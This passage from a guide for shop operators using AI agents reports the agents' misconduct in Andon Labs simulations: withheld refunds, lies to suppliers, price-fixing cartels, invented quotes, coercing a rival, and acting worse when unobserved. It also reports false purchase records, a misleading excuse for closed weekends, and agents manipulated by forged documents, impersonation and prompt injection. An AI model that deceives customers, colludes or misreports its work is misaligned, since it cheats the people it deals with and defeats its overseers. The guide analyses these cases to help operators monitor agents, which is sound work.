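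None of these orders would have come near a limit of $1,500 a day. The harness could have caught the napkin order by comparing it with the number the café uses in a month. The eggs and tomatoes are harder to catch with a rule, because the quantities would have been normal for another café. Anyone who works in the kitchen would have noticed them at once, so a barista is better placed to approve the weekly food order than somebody at head office.

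### Persuasion

Claudius gave discount codes to people who asked for them on Slack, and gave away some goods for free, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when 99% of the customers worked there. Claudius agreed and said it would stop offering discount codes, but started again within days.

The agents running Andon Labs' later vending machines made even worse deals. By August 2025 the company had seven machines in the offices of AI and technology companies, with total sales of just over $14,000 and no meaningful profit. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 started a happy hour in which everything cost $1. When a customer asked, it applied that price to a Tesla Cybertruck. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the bill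 with the credit he was buying.

Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000, more than three times the total sales of all seven machines. That overstates the harm, because credit costs a shop money only when customers use it. The agent cancelled the happy-hour orders after somebody questioned whether they were affordable and the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance. If the customers had been strangers, though, they might have insisted on the deal.

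A limit on the agent's card would not have prevented any of this, since the agent wasn't paying anybody. The till software needs its own limits, such as refusing any price below cost, selling credit only at face value, and holding any discount above 10% for approval. These rules work even when a customer has persuaded the agent to give a discount.

### What helped in Project Vend's second phase

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company and Andon Labs tried to fix Claudius by moving it to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and by adding tools, procedures and other agents. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

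| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking costs and delivery times before quoting | Higher, more realistic prices; among the changes with the most effect |
| Showing what each item had cost | Less risk of selling at a loss |
| Payment links | Customers could pay before Claudius ordered |
| A separate agent for T-shirts and other merchandise | Many profitable products |
| A supervising agent, Seymour Cash | Fewer discounts, but more refunds and credit |

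Under the supervisor, Seymour Cash, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but it also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Seymour Cash. The supervisor rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so they tended to have the same blind spots.

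A second agent can still be useful if it has a narrower job or different information. Anthropic thinks the merchandise agent worked well partly because its role was clearly separate. A shop that wants an automated supervisor could give it the accounts and a fixed margin to maintain, but not show it customers' messages. The operator should also track discounts, refunds, credits and free goods as a single total, because an agent that gives less of one may give more of another.

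The second phase doesn't show how much each change contributed, since Anthropic made them over the same months. The customers had also begun to tire of pestering Claudius for deals. Claudius still couldn't pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic kept payment out of its browser tools so that a person would check every purchase. The better results are therefore weak evidence of what it would have done with a payment card.

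The agents could still make promises. An engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, and Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each. A colleague then told the agents that a US law from 1958 bans trading in onion futures. After somebody reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. The harness can hold any message that offers a wage or a future price, as it does payments.

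### The newsroom machine

Anthropic's staff may have been easy on Claudius by then, so the company also let Wall Street Journal reporters test both setups in an environment it did not control. The Journal columnist Joanna Stern reported that the machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Reporters talked the first version into cutting its prices to zero, and it gave away a PlayStation 5 that it had bought for marketing. The second version had the supervising agent, but a reporter got past it with forged board minutes that suspended the supervisor's authority.

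The reporters were trying to break the machine, so the loss doesn't show what a shop would lose in an ordinary week. It does show that documents from a customer can persuade an agent more effectively than pleading. An agent can't reliably recognise a forged board decision in a chat, and the business shouldn't depend on it to do so. If price limits can be changed only in the harness's settings, which customers can't access, forged board minutes can't change them.

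### Theft

Some people went beyond asking and deceived the agent. Andon Labs' software showed its agents only the names of Slack users, so somebody made a profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee. The agent agreed to resell Apple MacBooks to the impostor for $5 each. Andon Labs lost nothing, because a person still had to make the final purchase.

The agent also showed poor judgement here, since even a real employee shouldn't get a laptop for $5. But better judgement about prices wouldn't stop an impostor who asks for something plausible, such as a refund to a new card. The harness should identify people by an account number that an impostor can't copy, and check it before letting anyone change a price, a payee or a limit.

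A thief who steals card details can shop elsewhere without the agent. Tokens and virtual cards restricted to one merchant protect against this.

### Choosing between sellers

An agent that buys also has to decide whom to buy from. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. A customer's agent had to find the restaurant or contractor that offered everything the customer wanted at the lowest price. The researchers measured the value of what customers received minus what they paid, and counted an order with anything missing as having no value.

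When three offers arrived one after another, the models chose the first between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest seller. The advantage was sometimes smaller. GPT-4.1, for example, chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of about 4.5. Even so, a supplier could gain more from answering quickly than from lowering its price.

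When the agents got 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figure probably understates its ability. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

Some sellers in the market cheated with invented awards, false reviews, warnings about rivals or prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the dishonest seller when it used prompt injection. But in some tests, Sonnet 4.5 and some other models took the first offer every time, so a model that resists manipulation may still buy carelessly.

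This was a simulation with models from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The remedy is simple enough to use anyway: the harness can collect quotes until a deadline and then show them to the model together. Most of the stronger models chose each of three identical businesses about equally often when they saw them in one list, which suggests that the problem is mainly caused by offers arriving one at a time. For regular stock, the operator can approve two or three suppliers so that the agent doesn't have to search for them.

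### Who bears the loss

If an agent buys something its owner didn't want, the owner will usually have to pay. The law protects people mainly against unauthorised payments, and an owner who connects a card to an agent has authorised it to buy things.

| Payment | A thief uses stolen details | The agent buys the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | The owner loses at most $50 in most cases | Probably the owner |
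| US personal debit card or account | $50 if the owner reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it; more after that | Probably the owner |
| US business account | Usually the business, if the bank followed an agreed security procedure | The business |
| EU card or account | Up to €50, unless the owner was grossly negligent; a business may have agreed to other terms | Probably the owner |

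For US credit cards, a payment is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. The $50 limit on the cardholder's liability for unauthorised payments also covers business cards, although a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to different terms with the issuer. Visa and Mastercard often waive the $50, with exceptions for some commercial cards.

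Under US rules for personal bank accounts, a customer who gives her card to a relative or co-worker who then spends more than she allowed is fully liable until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. If a court applied the same rule to an AI agent, privately telling the agent to spend no more than $200 would not protect its owner against the bank, and she would need a limit that the bank itself enforces.

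Business accounts fall under state commercial law, which is harsher on the account holder. A business can sometimes recover money that a thief transferred if it shows that the thief got in without help from its staff or systems. That would be hard to show if the thief had tricked the business's own AI agent.

In the EU, the Payment Services Directive of 2015 requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The bank also has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that somebody used the card may not be enough. Business customers can agree to waive several of these protections. EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a replacement in November 2025, so operators should check which rules now apply.

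The directive also requires strong authentication for most online payments, such as a fingerprint together with a registered phone. This often stops an agent from paying on its own. There are exceptions for small amounts and for payees the customer has marked as trusted, and a shop in the EU can mark its regular suppliers as trusted.

Card networks' rules allow chargebacks, in which the bank takes a payment back from the seller. Customers can usually request one if goods never arrive, are defective or don't match the description, or if the seller charged the wrong amount. Eggs that arrive fresh and on time meet none of these conditions. A consumer in the EU can return many goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, but a café that buys ingredients can't. The café depends on the supplier's goodwill, which an agent can quickly lose by sending "EMERGENCY" emails. Whether the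 order was a binding contract is a separate question.

### What is still unsettled

The hardest case, between theft and a bad purchase, is when a stranger's email gets the agent to pay a false invoice. The owner can argue that she allowed the agent to buy stock and never agreed to pay a criminal. The bank can reply that her agent sent the payment with valid credentials, and that she chose to let it read strangers' mail. The US rules and the EU directive predate such agents and don't mention them. A European bank might also argue that giving an agent the owner's login is gross negligence.

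Signed mandates would give both the owner and the bank better evidence in a dispute. A mandate would support the owner's claim that she never authorised a payment if the payment broke her conditions, but it would help the bank if the payment met them. AP2 leaves others to decide how to use this evidence, and its documentation expresses only a hope of helping the card networks settle who is liable. OpenAI says ChatGPT Wallet keeps a card's existing protections for eligible disputes. Its example is a defective item, which would be eligible whether the owner or the agent had ordered it.

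An operator can reduce this uncertainty by asking the card issuer and the bank, in writing, whether an agent may use the account and how they would treat a payment it was tricked into making. Some terms forbid sharing login details with anyone, and breaking them may weaken a claim that would otherwise succeed. The operator should also report a suspicious payment the day she finds it. US holders of personal accounts have 60 days from the bank statement to report unauthorised transfers before their potential losses become unlimited. The EU directive sets an outer limit of 13 months, which businesses and their banks can agree to change.

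## Checking the agent's work over weeks and months

An owner can report a bad payment in time, or deal with a closed shop or an unsent refund, only if somebody notices the problem. Such problems can build up over weeks even if the agent handles each task well, and the agent's own account of its work may hide them.

### Why months are harder than single tasks

Stocking a shop takes many orders that have to fit together, and at Andon Market they did not fit together well. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and too many candles. Any one order of candles may have been reasonable, but the agent has to know about the earlier orders to judge the next one.

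An agent loses track of old facts when they leave its context window and it doesn't look up its notes on them. It can also write a false note and later treat it as true. An agent that takes 60 actions a day and gets 99.5% of them right makes about nine mistakes a month. A person might do no better, but any mistake that enters the agent's memory can cause others.

Keeping more notes doesn't necessarily help. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulated business in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote one strategy document about 100 times per run. The model also created a dozen overlapping notes, with names such as "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". A model that opens one of these may rely on it even when another is newer.

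Opus 4.8 also did worse at its maximum reasoning effort than at a lower setting. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled the context window, so the harness had to compress earlier text more often and the agent forgot more. An operator who raises the reasoning effort should therefore check that the agent still remembers last week's decisions.

It is safer to keep one dated record for each subject, such as the rota or the open orders, in a database that the harness controls. The harness can add the relevant record to the context window before each decision, so the agent doesn't have to remember that the record exists.

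### The closed weekends

In spring 2026, people who tried to visit Andon Market at a weekend found it closed. Luna said it had decided on this for the early phase, to give the team a break and let it focus on operations. But Axel Backlund told Latent Space that Luna had lost track of its dedicated scheduling tools and begun to keep the rota in its own text files, which became a mess. After talking to the employees, he said, it more or less decided not to open. When it looked at the scheduling tools again, it found that it had assigned people to work on those weekends.

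Luna's explanation was plausible, since a new shop might well open only on weekdays, and an owner who asked why the shop was shut might have accepted it. Comparing the rota with the till would have revealed the problem on the first Saturday, when the shop had staff on the rota but no sales.

Stan reported that Luna also forgot the attendance policy it had written. In both cases the correct record existed and the agent didn't consult it, so a larger memory alone would not have helped.

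### Vendo's missing orders

An agent's notes can also be wrong from the start. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tested an Andon Labs agent called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for attendees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items it hadn't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

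The Fortune staff were trying to break Vendo, and it resisted some of their attempts, refusing to buy firearms and rejecting a forged letter on hotel letterhead. Lukas Petersson told Fortune that the agent is very good with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. An operator can limit how many orders are open at a time and have the harness mark an item as bought only when the supplier's confirmation arrives.

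Agents sometimes repeat mistakes that somebody has already corrected. Slashdot quotes an IEEE Spectrum article in which Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster in photos of the shop and asked a clerk to remove it. The clerk knew what it was, but Luna evidently didn't have that information when the next photo arrived. Permanently labeling the cover on the floor plan that the harness sends with each photo would probably solve this.

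### The shop's sales and losses

Thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote in Andon Market's blog post that revenue was growing. By September, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and the SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

The $40,000 difference probably understates the loss. Lichtenberg reports that the shop had two full-time employees. At San Francisco's minimum wage of more than $19 an hour, their wages alone would have come to over $33,000 in the 22 weeks since the opening. The remaining $7,000 could hardly have covered both the stock and the rent on a shop in Cow Hollow, so Andon Labs presumably paid some of these costs separately.

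Many new shops lose money in their first months, and a human manager might have lost as much with the same odd mix of goods. Luna's statement about revenue may have been accurate, since sales can grow every week while a business loses money. An operator should therefore choose the measure of success before the agent starts work. The most useful measure is the money left after paying for stock, wages, rent and the developer's charges, calculated from bank statements and bills.

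### How Vending-Bench 2 works

An agent can also make money in ways the owner would not accept. The best evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, the current version of Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation. Each model starts with $500 and, as in the first version, runs the business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the year-end bank balance, averaged over five runs.

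A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), according to TechFeed. Early models often broke down before the year was over. The founders told Latent Space that current models always finish the year. In spring 2026, though, these models still earned far less than Andon Labs thought a decent human would.

In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location. They use the same suppliers and can email, trade with and pay one another. The models are told that their rivals are AI agents, but see only human names for them. A tool lets the models report unfair behaviour to the management.

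### Refunds, cartels and a dependent rival

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a record $8,017.59 in the single-player version, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. It earned part of this dishonestly. When a customer asked for a refund on a faulty product, Opus promised one by email and never paid. The founders told Latent Space that, in its reasoning, Opus weighed honesty and the risk of bad reviews against the fact that "every dollar counts". According to the website Claude World, the model's review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

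Opus 4.6 also told a supplier that it bought 500 units a month exclusively from them, though it had been ordering from the supplier's competitors. The lie got it a 40% lower price. In the Arena, it organised a cartel with all three of its rivals to keep prices up. Such price-fixing is illegal in the United States and the European Union.

Petersson told Latent Space that Anthropic's Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, dictated the competitor's prices and threatened to cut off the supply. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, planned to do the same to a rival.

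Someone who read only the emails would have noticed the cartel, because the agents had to propose it to each other in writing. The refund lie is harder to find because the email promising the money was polite and looked correct. A reader would have had to check the model's reasoning or the bank statement to learn that the money was never sent.

### Which models did this

In their spring interview the founders said that every Anthropic model since Opus 4.6 had behaved this way, while OpenAI's and Google's newest models almost never did. They had run each model about ten times. The later results are more mixed:

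| Model | Reported in 2026 | Conduct in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Withheld refunds, lied to suppliers, organised a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | Paid none of hundreds of requested refunds, invented suppliers' quotes |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | Refunded every customer, cited real prices, but joined some price agreements |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Fixed prices less often; Andon Labs found no deception |
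| Claude Fable 5 | June | Started every cartel in five Arena runs, lied to a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, invented quotes |

GPT-5.5 played honestly and still earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena. In the July round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also recognised that price-fixing could violate US competition law but later proposed similar arrangements.

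That same week, Anthropic said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed. Both findings can be right, because a developer's figure describes the developer's own tests, and an operator who gives a model a profit target and a stream of refund requests puts it in a different situation.

A better-behaved model can be worse at running a shop. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a worthless "membership". The operator therefore has to test for both misbehavior and poor performance. When Andon Labs monitors agents running real vending machines, it looks separately at how well they do the job and whether they misbehave (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025).

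Successive models from the same company can behave differently. Andon Labs found deception in Opus 4.7 but none in Opus 4.8, and twelve days later it reported that Fable 5 had lied to a supplier. An operator who changes models should therefore check the new one's conduct.

### Is it only a simulation?

These agents ran in simulations, so nobody lost any money, and the models often identified the setting as simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". When Andon Labs told a model outright that it was in a simulation and its actions affected nobody, it behaved worse. This suggests that some of the misconduct would disappear in a real shop.

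The founders are less sure. They compare the question to video game violence, which people accept because players can tell the game from real life. Models are very good at spotting simulations, but it is unclear whether they recognise the real world equally well. Developers train them in many simulations, some of them presented as real, so a model running a real shop could mistake it for another test.

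The instruction to do whatever it takes to maximise the bank balance also encourages misconduct, and few owners would say that to a manager. When Andon Labs instead told models that only their ethics counted toward the score, the misconduct stopped. With wordings in between, it happened some of the time. An owner can therefore reduce the risk by asking for honest dealing as well as profit. But the wording doesn't explain everything, because GPT-5.5 paid its refunds under the same instructions as every other model in the benchmark.

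The number of runs is also small. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least that large would still occur about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but Andon Labs found that this explained only part of the difference.

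The simulation does show that these models can plan such conduct without anyone suggesting it. Andon Labs also noticed that when Opus 4.8 declined unethical offers, it tended to cite fear of punishment, whereas older models had given ethical reasons. Fable 5 refused insurance fraud but lied and colluded, and the company speculates that it avoided the misconduct that was easiest to detect. If that is right, an agent will behave better where it expects someone to check, so the operator should not tell it which messages a person will read.

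### Comparing the agent's records with outside ones

A daily check should use records that the agent didn't write. The operator needs her own access to the bank account, the till records and the suppliers' confirmations, because the agent's summary of them may repeat its mistakes.

| The agent's record | Outside record | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and refunds | Bank and card statements | A promised refund that it never paid |
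| Items bought | Suppliers' confirmations and delivery notes | Orders that exist only in its notes, as with Vendo |
| Stock | A person's count | Theft, breakage or a false entry |
| Rota and opening hours | Clock-in times and the day's first sale | A shop closed by mistake |

Ordinary software can make most of these comparisons every evening and send the owner only the mismatches. For refunds, the harness can open an entry whenever a customer requests one, and close the entry only when the bank record shows the payment or a person approves the refusal. Any entry still open after three days goes to a person.

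Someone in the shop needs to check the stock. An employee can count five products a day, which covers a shop with 100 products in 20 working days. The software should choose which products to count, so that neither the agent nor the employee can avoid an awkward shelf. An automatic counter shouldn't replace the employee until somebody has tested it. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* that Starbucks dropped an AI stock-counting system after nine months because it miscounted and slowed down the baristas.

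The agent's memory also needs reviewing, perhaps once a month. The owner can pick 20 notes at random, check each one against an outside record, and delete duplicates and anything out of date.

### How many messages to read

Comparing records won't reveal a rude reply, a false claim to a supplier or a proposal to fix prices. Somebody has to read messages to find these, but a large enough random sample will do.

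Suppose 1% of the agent's messages contain a certain fault. The chance that *n* randomly chosen messages are all free of it is 0.99^*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the reader needs 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so she has to read 299 messages.

| Share of messages with the fault | Messages to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
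| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At half a minute each, 299 messages take about two and a half hours to read. Spread over a month, that is ten messages, or five minutes, a day. But if a fault began a week ago, the reader has checked only 70 messages since then and has about a 50% chance of having seen it. After a change of model or instructions, it makes sense to read a month's worth in the first few days.

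The formula assumes that the agent sends far more messages than the owner reads. If it sent only 600 in a month and 6 were faulty, reading 235 would be enough. The formula also assumes that the owner recognises every fault she reads. If she misses half of them, she needs to read 598 messages from a much larger total. Emails and phone calls may need separate samples, because different models may produce them and a fault that is common in one channel can be rare in the total.

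A person who reads a random sample of messages will probably miss something that happened only once. The harness can flag every message that mentions a refund, a competitor's price or a legal claim, and the person can read those as well as the sample.

Another model can help with the rest. Andon Labs asks Claude Code to look through its logs for anything interesting. The founders told Latent Space that it used to describe things as "super interesting" when they weren't, until it reported Opus 4.6's lies and cartels. They also skim the logs themselves and think they still miss some things. An operator can test the model used for this by adding ten known faults to a copy of the log and counting how many it finds.

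How much reasoning the log contains depends on the model. The founders couldn't read Grok's reasoning, and Petersson acknowledged that OpenAI's models might only be better at hiding misconduct. Outside records matter more when a model's reasoning is unreadable or the model may be hiding misconduct.

### Asking the people it deals with

Some problems don't appear in the log. A clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. The log may show only that Luna gave the instruction. Talking with each employee for five minutes every week would reveal such problems, as well as any mistakes by the agent that staff correct without reporting.

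Customers and suppliers know whether the agent kept its promises. Once a month, a person could write to ten of them, chosen at random, and ask what the agent last agreed to and whether it happened. The answers should go to that person's own address. An agent that is trying to avoid paying a refund may not pass on a complaint about it. TechRepublic also warns that an agent may learn that complaints have no consequences if the business has no good way to escalate them. The shop's receipts and emails should give customers a second contact address that the agent can't access.

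### Stopping the agent from a phone

The owner may be at home or on a train when a check finds something serious, so the controls for the card, the mailbox and the harness have to work from her phone and without the agent's cooperation.

An agent that would obey a message may still read it too late. At Anthropic's vending machine, the supervising agent, Seymour Cash, once told Claudius not to make a purchase because Seymour would handle it. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until after it had placed the order. Freezing the card would have stopped the payment at any point before it went through.

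The owner should decide in advance what justifies stopping the agent, so that she doesn't have to work it out during an incident. For a small shop, this could be any payment to an unknown payee, more than $200 that nobody can explain by the end of the day, or a message that threatens someone. She should also practise stopping the agent once a month, outside opening hours, and time how long it takes until the last tool stops working. A colleague should be able to stop it too.

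Restarting the agent takes more care than stopping it, because it will resume from the same notes that led to its mistakes. Before the restart, a person has to correct those notes, cancel any half-finished orders and tell the staff which of the agent's recent instructions still apply.

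## Who is answerable for what the agent does

Stopping an agent and correcting its notes doesn't compensate a customer it has already cheated. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *Agentic AI Part II* that an agent can't own money, be a party to a contract, pay damages or appear in court. Responsibility therefore falls on people and companies, and the kind of harm determines which ones.

### Contracts that nobody read

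When Luna orders candles by email and the supplier accepts, the contract is between the supplier and Andon Labs. US states settled this with the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that nearly all of them have adopted, often word for word, as in Minnesota Legislature's *325L.14 Automated Transactions*. Under section 14, software can form a contract with a person or with other software, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what it did. According to the official comments, the software is a tool of the person who uses it, and the intention to make a contract comes from programming and using the tool.

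The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules, such as a carmaker's computer that reorders parts when stock runs low. They foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the law.

Section 10 covers mistakes, and it mainly helps people dealing with somebody else's agent. Suppose a customer types 50 candles when she means 5. She can cancel if the shop's agent gave her no chance to correct the error, as long as she reports it promptly, returns the candles and hasn't benefited from them. She loses this right if the agent repeats the order and waits for her to confirm it, so a confirmation step protects the shop as well as the customer.

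The section gives an operator no such right when its own agent makes the mistake. The ordinary law of mistake applies, and it usually releases a business only if the other side had reason to know of the error or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A supplier who gets an order for 1,200 candles from a shop that always buys 12 may have reason to question it. A supplier who gets an order like Mona's for 120 eggs would have no such reason, because plenty of cafés need that many. The customer who got a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 from a vending-machine agent almost certainly knew the price was wrong.

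What counts as knowledge is less clear when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered automated cryptocurrency trades that a fault had priced at about 250 times the market rate. Because the trading software followed fixed rules, the majority looked at what its programmer knew, and decided that the exchange had no right to cancel the trades. This approach is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote a rule that produced the order.

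### False statements to customers

The best-known decision on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. The policy on the airline's website did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

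Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the airline was treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had linked to the correct page, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

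The Air Canada ruling was a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care, and the airline had provided no information about its chatbot. An operator with good test records would have had more evidence that it took care.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving toward strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for what chatbots state on a company's website. Its main new evidence is a decision by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany. A cosmetic-medicine company's chatbot had allegedly described its two doctors as specialists in fields such as plastic surgery. The court held both doctors responsible as managing directors, regardless of what data the chatbot had used, but allowed an appeal. The article identifies no comparable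 US decision as of June 2026.

Another German court, in Munich, held Google liable that month for AI search summaries that linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and that they can check the sources (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). The court rejected this argument. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court described the summaries as an expression of Google's business activities.

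All three decisions concern words on a website, but an agent's email promising a refund isn't very different. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also covers actions in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), which warns businesses that they are responsible for an agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied it. It uses refunds as an example and recommends that somebody with suitable experience regularly review the agent's decisions. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

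### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred the argument that Air Canada tried. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Federation of Labor Unions supported the bill, and the industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

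The law stops a defendant from arguing that the AI acted alone, but it creates no new liability. A claimant still has to prove an ordinary case, such as negligence or breach of contract. The defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was also at fault. Andon Labs couldn't defend itself by saying that Luna acted alone, but it could argue that a supplier's software had failed.

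Foreseeability will probably be the most contested of these points. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. Public test results make this more likely. Andon Labs has published reports of several models that withheld refunds and fixed prices in its simulations, so an operator who gives one of those models a profit target would struggle to claim that such conduct was unexpected.

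Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has taken a similar position at the federal level. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he argued in September 2026 that an AI agent is a tool and that audit trails, the logs of who instructed it to do what, "tell the real story". The commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluator METR after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that no rule or court decision yet supports Ferguson's view.

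### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software for the first time. An AI system counts as a product even if customers use it as an online service, according to Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024). DataGuidance's *EU* adds that the company that develops the system counts as its manufacturer.

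| Covered | Left out |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Purely financial loss, such as an unpaid refund |
| Damage to private property | Damage to the defective product itself, or to property used only for work |
| Loss or corruption of private data | Loss of data used for work |
| Claims by individuals | Claims by companies |

Privacy violations and discrimination don't count by themselves either. The directive therefore doesn't cover most of the harm that Luna and Mona have caused, including the time they wasted for suppliers and officials. It might help a customer with a nut allergy who became ill after a café's agent wrongly told her that a cake was safe. She would still have to show that the software was defective, though a court can presume this if the manufacturer withholds evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.

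An operator who only uses an agent is not its manufacturer, but an operator who substantially modifies the agent can become its manufacturer. The EU had planned a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier in AI cases. The European Commission dropped it in 2025, so claims against a careless operator still depend on each country's law.

### Who acts when an agent uses a website

The most important US appeals court decision on agents so far is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, from August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that the assistant did not have permission to use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main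 US law against hacking, and won a preliminary injunction.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, lifted the injunction. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant was a tool, not a person. The user's own browser had contacted Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only analysed screenshots and sent back instructions, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the store.

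The ruling helps developers more than operators. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against users. A shop whose agent buys from a site that bans agents may therefore face a claim for breach of contract. Ropes & Gray add that the outcome could change if the supplier's servers contact the site directly, as they may when a shop rents its harness as an online service. The law professor Eric Goldman commented that a supplier that helps its users enough may cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become responsible itself.

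Hacking law also requires intent. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in September that this makes the law hard to apply to agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan. If a shop's agent broke into a supplier's system without anyone asking it to, the supplier might have a better chance with a negligence claim.

### A price agreement and a missing refund

To test these rules on conduct like that in Andon Labs' simulations, suppose an agent runs a candle shop in San Francisco. It emails a rival shop, and the two agree to raise their price for a certain candle from $20 to at least $24. Over the next few months, the shop sells 500 of these candles and the rival sells 700. The agent also promises a customer a $60 refund for a faulty lamp and never pays it. The owner doesn't know about the price agreement or the refund promise.

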